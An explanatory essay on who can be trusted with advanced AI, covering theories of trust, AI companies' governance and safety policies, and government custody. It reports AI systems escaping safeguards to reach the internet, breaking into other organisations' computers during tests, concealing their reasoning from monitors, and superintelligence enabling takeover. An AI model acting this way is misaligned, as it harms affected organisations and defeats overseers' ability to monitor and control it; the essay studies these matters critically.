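# Who can be trusted with advanced AI: companies, governments, and which states

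## What does it mean to trust someone with advanced AI?

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their more capable successors, up to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (US official documents since September 2026 also use "super intelligence" for AI in general.) A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems, and the governments of those two countries have growing influence over what the companies do. Nearly everyone else will live with the results without having chosen those companies or governments.

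The debate over whom to trust with advanced AI grows out of that gap. People disagree about whether companies or governments would be safer holders, and some think the United States would be safer than China. Others would rather not trust any single holder, and would rely on inspection or shared ownership instead. All of these positions depend on an idea of trust, but people often mean quite different things by the word. It helps to start with what the trusted party would be holding.

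### What a custodian controls

A custodian is whoever makes the main decisions about an advanced AI system. Five powers matter most:

- Training. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model (at present nearly always a company), decides what to build, how fast, and what behaviour to train into it.
- Model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model, so a thief with a copy becomes a custodian too.
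- Access. Someone decides who gets to use the model, and who gets it first.
- Permitted uses. Someone decides whether customers may use it for, say, weapons or surveillance.
- The off switch. Someone can shut the system down, or cut off one user.

One party can hold some of these powers without the others. For example, a developer that releases an open-weight model, which means publishing the model's weights, chose how to train it. But anyone with the hardware can then run the model for any purpose, and the developer cannot switch it off.

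### Who holds these powers today

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that private firms make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI (the most advanced systems): what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A few firms in a few jurisdictions control the chokepoints, such as computing power and cloud services.

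Training is the clearest case. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both announcements. Both companies made these decisions themselves and were free to decide otherwise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to give the government authority to block training or releases. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reported that no new laws had passed in the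 eleven weeks after his first call for oversight.

The US government is a customer, a regulator and, since the summer of 2026, something close to a licenser of advanced AI. As a customer, it can push for the terms it wants. Chesterman mentions the Defense Department's public quarrel with Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked that Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. As a regulator, it has the most control over chips, because export controls limit who abroad can buy the advanced semiconductors that training requires. Regulatory control can weaken quickly, though. The Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

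The licensing role is newer and less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose themselves which organisations got their most powerful cybersecurity models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had started to dictate who gets access, but a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change as a shift of power from the tech giants to the government.

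It is hard to tell from outside how far the shift goes. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished a month later, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

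Alongside this semi-secret licensing, six companies have signed a public accord at the White House that is not legally binding. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the accord does not assign any public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

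Companies also build advanced AI in China, but the state has more formal powers over them. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights, so neither the company nor the party can shut those models off abroad.

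### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which Annette Baier wrote when moral philosophers had said little about trust, defines it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Baier argues that nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so people have to leave some of it within reach of others, who can then harm it as well as help. Similarly, a company that is able to guard an AI model's weights is also able to misuse them.

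Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his habits, and if he had slept in one morning they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trusting someone means counting on their good will, rather than only on their habits, fears or greed. In Baier's example, shoppers who no longer trust anyone can still rely on a shopkeeper's love of profit to keep poison off the shelves. Similarly, a country might rely on an American company to keep its service running because the country pays well. That could be sensible while the money lasts, but it isn't trust in Baier's sense.

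The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude that one party has, and trustworthiness as a property of the other party. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy, or fail to trust someone who is trustworthy. Trust is well-grounded if its target is trustworthy, and justified if the truster has good evidence, and it can be either without the other. So a survey showing that the public trusts a company measures the public's attitude, not whether the company is trustworthy. There is also a "neutral space" between trust and distrust, a phrase from the philosopher Karen Jones that the encyclopedia's *Notes to Trust* quotes. Someone can therefore decline to trust OpenAI or the Chinese state without distrusting either.

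The political theorist Russell Hardin argued that I trust you because I think it is in your own interest to take my interests seriously, since you value continuing our relationship. He called this "encapsulated interest" (*Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2002, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on trust in records). The idea is attractive for thinking about companies and states as custodians of advanced AI, because we can ask what they would lose by treating people badly without having to guess at their feelings.

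The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection to Hardin's account. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He looks after enough of their interests to make them stay, but ignores the one they don't know is at stake. Hardin's account seems to count him as trustworthy, but the women would not. An AI developer could likewise keep its customers content enough to stay without serving all their interests, particularly when they can't see what it does with the model.

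*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), a management paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, splits trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is sticking to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The split is useful because a custodian of advanced AI can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a kind and honest custodian may still be bad at computer security.

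None of this applies neatly to institutions. A company has no feelings towards anybody, and the person whose integrity reassured everyone may leave. Hardin himself doubted that trust was the right way to think about citizens and their government. Möllering (2013), in *Comment on Hardin, 'Government without trust'*, replied that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far. That seems right for AI custodians too, provided we focus less on whether an institution means well and more on what would keep it behaving well after its leaders or incentives change.

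### Four tests for a custodian

Four tests adapt these accounts to institutions, and they apply to companies and governments alike:

- Competence: can it keep the system safe? This is the ability of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. It includes keeping thieves away from the weights, and also avoiding loss of control, where an AI system acts against its custodian's wishes in a way the custodian cannot stop.
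- Aims: whose interests does it serve? Benevolence belongs here, and so does Hardin's encapsulated interest.
- Accountability: can others stop or punish it?
- Verifiability: can outsiders check?

Accountability and verifiability do much of the job that integrity does for a person. A purist might object that they have no place in an account of trust at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, past some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one is trusting them. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, passes on an extreme case from Hardin: if I am holding a gun to your head, I can be so sure of what you will do that trust is irrelevant. The purist is right about the word. But nobody has that kind of hold over a major government or a leading AI developer, so some trust is left over however good the checks are. And the practical question is whether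 it is wise to leave advanced AI in particular hands, which depends on the courts and auditors around those hands as well as on the character of their owner. (Whether inspection could replace trust altogether is a separate and harder question.)

Suppose a company is competent and well-meaning, but nobody outside it can check or stop it. Its engineers have never lost control of a model or let anyone steal one, and its founders sincerely want everyone to benefit. The founders also hold all the voting shares, admit no auditors, and operate where no regulator has authority over training. Suppose also that anyone who trusts this company today will come to no harm.

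It still fails as a custodian. Outsiders know about its skill and good intentions only from the company, and a careless or cynical company would issue the same press releases. Trust in it would be well-grounded, since the company deserves it, but poorly justified, since outsiders lack the evidence. Nothing holds the company to its good aims either. They could change if the founders retire, or if a rival pulls ahead and the company starts cutting corners. Outsiders would not see the change, and could do nothing about it if they did.

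A custodian should not necessarily have the highest possible public trust score. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites recent work by Busuioc and Maggetti, who argue for calibrated trust, based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than as much trust as possible. The public would be right to trust this company somewhat less than it deserves.

### Who trusts whom, and with what

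"Can we trust the US government with AI?" is an incomplete question because it leaves out what the government would be trusted to do. Most people would trust their dentist with their teeth but not with their pension. Baier proposed that trust has three parts, in which A trusts B with valued thing C. In Hardin's version, A trusts B to do X.

What someone is trusted with also limits what they may do. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He may mean well, but he has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, which makes him untrustworthy as a babysitter. A government that was given the power to screen models for dangerous hacking skills, and used it to favour friendly companies, would also be exceeding its trust, and with less good will. Who is being trusted matters just as much. Flanders and Nungsari stress that trust in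 an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable, so someone can think a chatbot is excellent and still distrust the company that made it.

Once all three places are filled in, people can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same custodian. Suppose the US government decides who gets the strongest American models, and three parties ask whether to trust it.

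An American citizen can vote and sue, so she has some means of holding a custodian accountable. Her privacy may be at stake, and her own government has more power over it than any other custodian does. An allied government cannot vote in American elections, but it has treaties and something to bargain with. It might well trust Washington to keep the weights out of criminal hands, but not to keep access open during a trade dispute. A rival government expects ill will and will not trust Washington's aims, but it may still be able to trust Washington with some things. Baier observes that we trust declared enemies not to fire when we lay down our arms and put out a white flag. A rival might similarly trust the United States to avoid an accident that would hurt both countries.

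These verdicts don't contradict each other. Competence is roughly the same whoever asks, since the security of the weights doesn't depend on who is asking. Aims and accountability depend heavily on who is asking, and so does verifiability when a custodian shows some people more than others. Some verdicts are still better than others. An ally, for example, would be mistaken to assume that American interests will always match its own.

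### Why advanced AI raises the stakes

In everyday life, people can often recover from trusting the wrong person. Someone who hires a bad accountant may lose some money and then find a better one. Baier remarks that we mostly realise what trust involves after it has hurt us, which is tolerable if we can try again.

A mistake about whom to trust with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. Nobody can recall a model's weights once copies have spread. Loss of control might be permanent if the system were capable enough. In a memo quoted by Ya Libnan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. AI could also concentrate power, giving a very small group control over a society or the world. That group could then dismantle the elections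 and courts that would otherwise correct the mistake. People disagree about how likely these outcomes are, but a modest chance of an irreversible mistake justifies asking for much stronger evidence of trustworthiness than we would ask of an accountant.

On Hardin's account, a trustworthy party behaves well because it values the relationship, and advanced AI may also weaken that motive. Governments have needed soldiers, taxpayers and officials, and companies have needed staff and customers, so each has had some reason to care what those people think. A government or company whose AI systems could do most of that work would need them less. This is speculative, since no present system comes close to replacing a whole population's cooperation, but it suggests that past good behaviour is weaker evidence than usual of future behaviour.

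Roughly four in five of the people affected by advanced AI live outside the United States and China, and they can't vote out the officials who oversee the developers. International rules do little for them so far. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. The governments left out can still regulate what companies sell in their own markets and bargain as customers, but they have no say over training systems or shutting them down.

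## Can AI companies be trusted to police themselves?

AI companies already make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, and the simplest arrangement would leave those decisions with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for roughly that at a San Francisco conference in September 2026. "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," he said, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*. He agreed that people were right to be afraid of AI, but he was confident that the industry could build it safely, and he said companies would "slow down or stop" if they couldn't keep safety ahead of capabilities. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told the same conference that the industry didn't need new laws, because a leader who lacks confidence in a product can choose not to release it.

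Altman was asking for trust, and the industry doesn't have much of it. A month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called the public's hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. He thought ordinary people were suspicious of both companies and governments. But we can't tell from the public mood whether Altman is right.

Under self-policing, a company writes its own safety rules, tests its own models and decides whether they pass. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the industry's safety testing already works this way, although OpenAI, for one, also brings in outside researchers.

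### What companies have going for them

The first argument for leaving companies in charge of advanced AI is their technical skill. The people who know most about a frontier model and how it behaves when something goes wrong usually work for the company that built it. Any government that took over would have to hire them or depend on them.

AI companies also compete with one another, so a customer who distrusts OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google more easily than a citizen can change governments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that competition rewards safety because a lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind", and that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. Staff can also object or resign. And because a company has no army or police, it can close someone's account but can't imprison them. If every institution eventually gets a bad leader, it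 makes sense to prefer one whose leader cannot use force.

AI companies are skilled at building models, but controlling them is a different skill. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, researchers at the leading companies doubt whether they can reliably monitor their most advanced internal models. Some of those models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The companies may well be more competent than anyone else to oversee these models, but still not competent enough to do it reliably.

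Competition is a good check on faults that customers notice, and Zuckerberg is probably right that nobody wants to buy an assistant that ignores instructions. It is a much weaker check on harm to other people. If a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the company's customers may never notice and have no particular reason to leave. OpenAI thinks careful companies need protection from careless ones, which they wouldn't if caution reliably helped them compete. It said in November that its September pause in training had hurt it competitively, and it called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out, Business Standard reported.

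Courts have barely begun to deal with harm caused by AI. Families have sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the first lawsuits over loss of control. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harms that victims can identify, as long as the company can afford the damages. It gives them much less reason to avoid a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and there might be no courts left after a permanent loss of control.

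Staff have been a better check on AI companies. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But this check will weaken if companies come to need their staff less. Anthropic has said that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged.

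The best of these arguments, at least for AI at today's level, is that companies have no army. Even so, a company can acquire power over a government without using force. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) includes the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could become unable to restrain AI if they later wanted to. Barnett classes that influence as reversible, but he thinks it worsens society's dependence on AI, which he classes as difficult to reverse.

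### Racing and owners

The main argument against trusting companies with advanced AI is that a company may see a danger clearly and still feel unable to stop. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a description of its business and risks for investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of that filing, concludes that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei has called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there, and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company that believes self-improvement is both dangerous and necessary to compete has a strong motive to judge its own safeguards sufficient.

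The day before the share sale, more than a thousand people, including Nobel laureates, signed a public statement about the risks that Anthropic was taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, organised the statement. The sale raised more than $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record.

Even a company with no competitors might favour its owners. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives OpenAI's record on advertising as an example in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026). Altman said in 2024 that advertising in AI was "uniquely unsettling", and in January 2026 OpenAI announced personalised ads. Abiri concludes that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". The example is weaker than he suggests, because Altman had also called ads "a last resort", which left open the possibility of using them.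 But a statement with such an exception is a poor guide to what a company will do when it needs money.

The leading companies don't deny that they face these pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up legal structures that are supposed to hold them to their missions when those missions conflict with making money, and both publish safety policies.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it needed investors, it set up a for-profit subsidiary and left the nonprofit's directors in control of it. On 17 November 2023 those directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four days after the firing, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

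People still disagree about why the board dismissed its chief executive. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the board reportedly acted in part over safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, cites an independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust instead. Either way, the board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep him out. The episode also complicates the hope that staff will act as a check on company leaders, because here they used their power to protect the chief executive from the board overseeing him.

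Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", as Gioino explains. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent. Fried thinks something similar happened to OpenAI's directors, who believed Altman could not be trusted to run a safe OpenAI but ended up with him in charge and the safety-minded directors gone.

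Only three companies have ever had mission guardians of this kind (Anthropic is the third), which is too few to establish a general rule. But the pattern suggests that a formal veto is of little use if the people who hold it can't withstand the backlash from using it.

OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. A memorandum with California's attorney general also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own safety thresholds.

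That power is real, and a state official has it in writing. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, prefers it to earlier proposals under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she also sees a weakness, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

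The arrangement could still fail in two ways. The committee could never use its veto, for fear of repeating the events of 2023. Or OpenAI could renegotiate. Fried says he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its guardian is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors they elected would gradually increase. That number is now four out of seven.

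The founders control much of the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that Mowshowitz read, describes a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public investors can therefore buy most of the economic interest in Anthropic without being able to outvote its founders. This protects the company against shareholders who want it to cut corners, but it doesn't protect anyone against the founders.

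For that, people have to look to the trust, whose power is indirect. It can't dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace the directors who could. It's also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach those directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that the board have the final say. He also calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped choose the first ones.

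The board's composition also matters. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the right to break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an account of the arrangements before the share sale. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

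It is hard to say who could get rid of the trust. Before the share sale, Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it and remove its directors. Mowshowitz, reading the later filing, says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how these powers interact.

Fried likes the investors' "kill switch" because he thinks guardians who know that investors can remove them will back off before they do anything ruinous. He therefore expects the structure to last longer than OpenAI's did in 2023. He may be right, and a trust that survives for decades could do more good than one that makes a single stand and loses. But advanced AI may be most dangerous when stopping would cost investors the most, and guardians who back off whenever investors strongly object will back off then too.

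### Published safety policies

Companies also set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the Foundation's committee can step in. Yet the chief executive may himself have the most to gain from a release.

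Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

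The reasoning is that a careful company may achieve nothing by stopping alone, because its less careful rivals would end up with the most capable systems. Amodei made a related argument in November, writing that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

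This argument has some merit. A pause by one company out of five or six might well leave the world no safer, and that company would lose its influence over the others. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, which is better than leaving a promise in place and ignoring it. But the same argument works against almost any promise that requires a sacrifice. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company with a comfortable lead can slow down at little risk even without a pledge. Anthropic removed the pledge for the situation in which outsiders most needed it, and it could do so without permission from anyone outside the company.

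### What the companies did in 2026

Until recently, arguments about self-policing had to rely mostly on documents like these. In 2026 several AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, and outsiders could see how the companies responded. The useful questions about each case are who discovered the break-in, how soon the company disclosed it, and what the company paused.

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its systems and was the first to raise the alarm. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had been responsible. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

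Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it declined to name. Anthropic found the breaches itself by reviewing 141,000 test runs. But the runs dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the breaches may have gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

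News emerged on 5 August that Meta's Muse model had broken into another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. Google's disclosure was the slowest. It reported on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had made inquiries, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Four months is a long time for an affected company to wait if nobody has told it privately, and the public might have waited even longer without the newspaper's inquiries.

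On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Ten days later Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through a far larger backlog. Many of those incidents may turn out to be trivial, and the total is a poor measure of how much harm anyone suffered. But the backlog suggests that the companies had not kept up with the behaviour of the systems they were running. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts.

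AI companies' record on competence is poor. Several of the most skilled companies in the world lost track of what their systems were doing during tests, when they should have been watching most closely. Their record on verifiability is mixed. Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them, while two of the other cases became public with help from a victim or a newspaper. Comparing companies this way requires care, however, because a developer that never reviews its logs will have nothing to disclose and will look safer than Anthropic.

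There is also evidence in the companies' favour. Patrick Hillman, an executive at the AI company Logical Intelligence, responded to Altman's appeal by telling developers who think their work is dangerous to "show us what you are prepared to stop doing". OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its September pause. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by a few weeks, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that it would not slow down on its own. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

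Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after the share sale, when it already had the money. That timing is not a strong reason to doubt its motives, since a newly listed company has every reason to keep its new shareholders happy. It makes more sense to take the pauses at face value. They show that companies will give up weeks of progress, and sometimes a release, when their own staff are worried or their systems have just misbehaved, but not whether a company would give up a year while a rival pulled ahead. Each company also decided for itself when its pause would end, so the pauses are evidence about its aims but not of accountability.

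### Who gave them the right to decide?

Abiri would object to a company policing itself even if it passed every test of competence and good intentions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" that describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. Abiri calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind and doesn't doubt that its writers were serious, but he argues that they had no authority to settle such questions for everyone else. A team in San Francisco chose the values of a model that people in dozens of countries use.

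Abiri argues that publishing a rule doesn't make it legitimate, because publication gives people no way to reject the rule or remove those who wrote it. He therefore rejects the defense that someone has to choose and Anthropic at least chose thoughtfully and explained its choices, which he says confuses transparency with legitimacy. He even thinks a very thorough document can make matters worse by making questions the public should still be arguing about look settled.

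Abiri has evidence that the public would have chosen different principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Researchers then trained a model on the public's principles, and it showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's, while doing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention any of this.

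The experiment shows that companies can consult the public without necessarily making the model worse. It is less clear whether it shows how to get a mandate. Two lists can differ by half because they emphasise different things, without contradicting each other. Neither a thousand Americans nor Anthropic can authorise anything on behalf of a user in Nairobi or Jakarta.

Abiri also points out that the constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not some specialised ones, and that the company has said models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. That instruction may not apply to military models, where it might matter most. When the company refused certain military uses in early 2026, it relied on its contract.

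The strongest reply to Abiri is that elected bodies could have regulated AI and have mostly chosen not to. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or by firms they license. LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists* reported that, in the same week as Altman's appeal, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Companies can't wait for a legislature before giving a model values, because every model behaves in some way. On this view, company rule is a stopgap, and criticising the companies for it puts too little blame on politicians.

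This does excuse the companies for making decisions in the meantime. But the democratic approval for self-policing is at most weak, even though American voters chose a president who prefers to leave AI companies alone. Only Americans voted, and a government that declines to make rules hasn't thereby endorsed the ones that companies make. Barnett also describes the danger that company influence and public dependence grow while everyone waits, which could make self-policing hard to end. Altman himself seems to accept the principle of democratic control. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* discusses a post in which he wrote that "it is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies".

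The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary pledge on auditors and board committees that six companies signed, is the nearest thing to public authorisation so far (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The auditors may see things that outsiders currently can't, but the companies choose and pay them. The accord also has no public authority behind it, so a company that ignored it would break a public promise but no law.

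## Would governments be safer custodians than companies?

A government can make rules for every AI developer in its territory and punish the ones that break them, which no company or voluntary accord can do. Some people want governments to go further and own the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership, always with the same argument.

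Thierer may be right about the pattern, but the argument's age doesn't make it wrong, and the US Congress accepted it for atomic energy in 1946. A bigger problem with the debate is that "government control" can mean anything from a duty to report accidents to a state-owned data centre, and a person can reasonably want the first and fear the second.

### Degrees of state control

A government that wants more say over advanced AI has at least five options:

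- Regulation. The government sets rules, such as a duty to test models or report incidents, and companies decide everything that the rules leave open.
- Licensing. A company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model.
- Contracting. The government pays a company to build or run AI systems for it, and bargains over the terms like any large customer.
- Partial control. The government takes a special stake in the company. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. (The TVA is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.) He also mentions non-voting shares, which would pass some of the profits to citizens but wouldn't give them any control.
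- Full nationalisation. The government owns the weights and the computers, and its officials decide what to train and who may use it.

The United States has done little of this by law. On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. Clayton cited Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. A reporting duty would be mild regulation. The White House's informal say over who gets the strongest cybersecurity models is closer to licensing, though Congress has never legislated for it.

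### The case for government custody

One argument for state control is based on limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage their company does. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece, points out that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that someone can compensate the victims afterwards. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, so the state has to act beforehand, through licences, independent tests and a legal power to halt dangerous work. This seems to justify licensing, but it gives no reason for state ownership.

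In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research nonprofit Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar ask who should run the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They suppose that AGI then improves itself so quickly that the project has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. The project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. Whoever governs the project would by default decide whom the AI obeys, and would in effect have become a world government.

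MacAskill and Hadshar think a company would be a poor custodian of advanced AI. Nobody designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. If the AI obeys the chief executive, the result is probably autocracy. If it obeys the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or start ignoring them. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023 but ended up reinstating him, and he had no superintelligence to help him. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, a tiny part of society.

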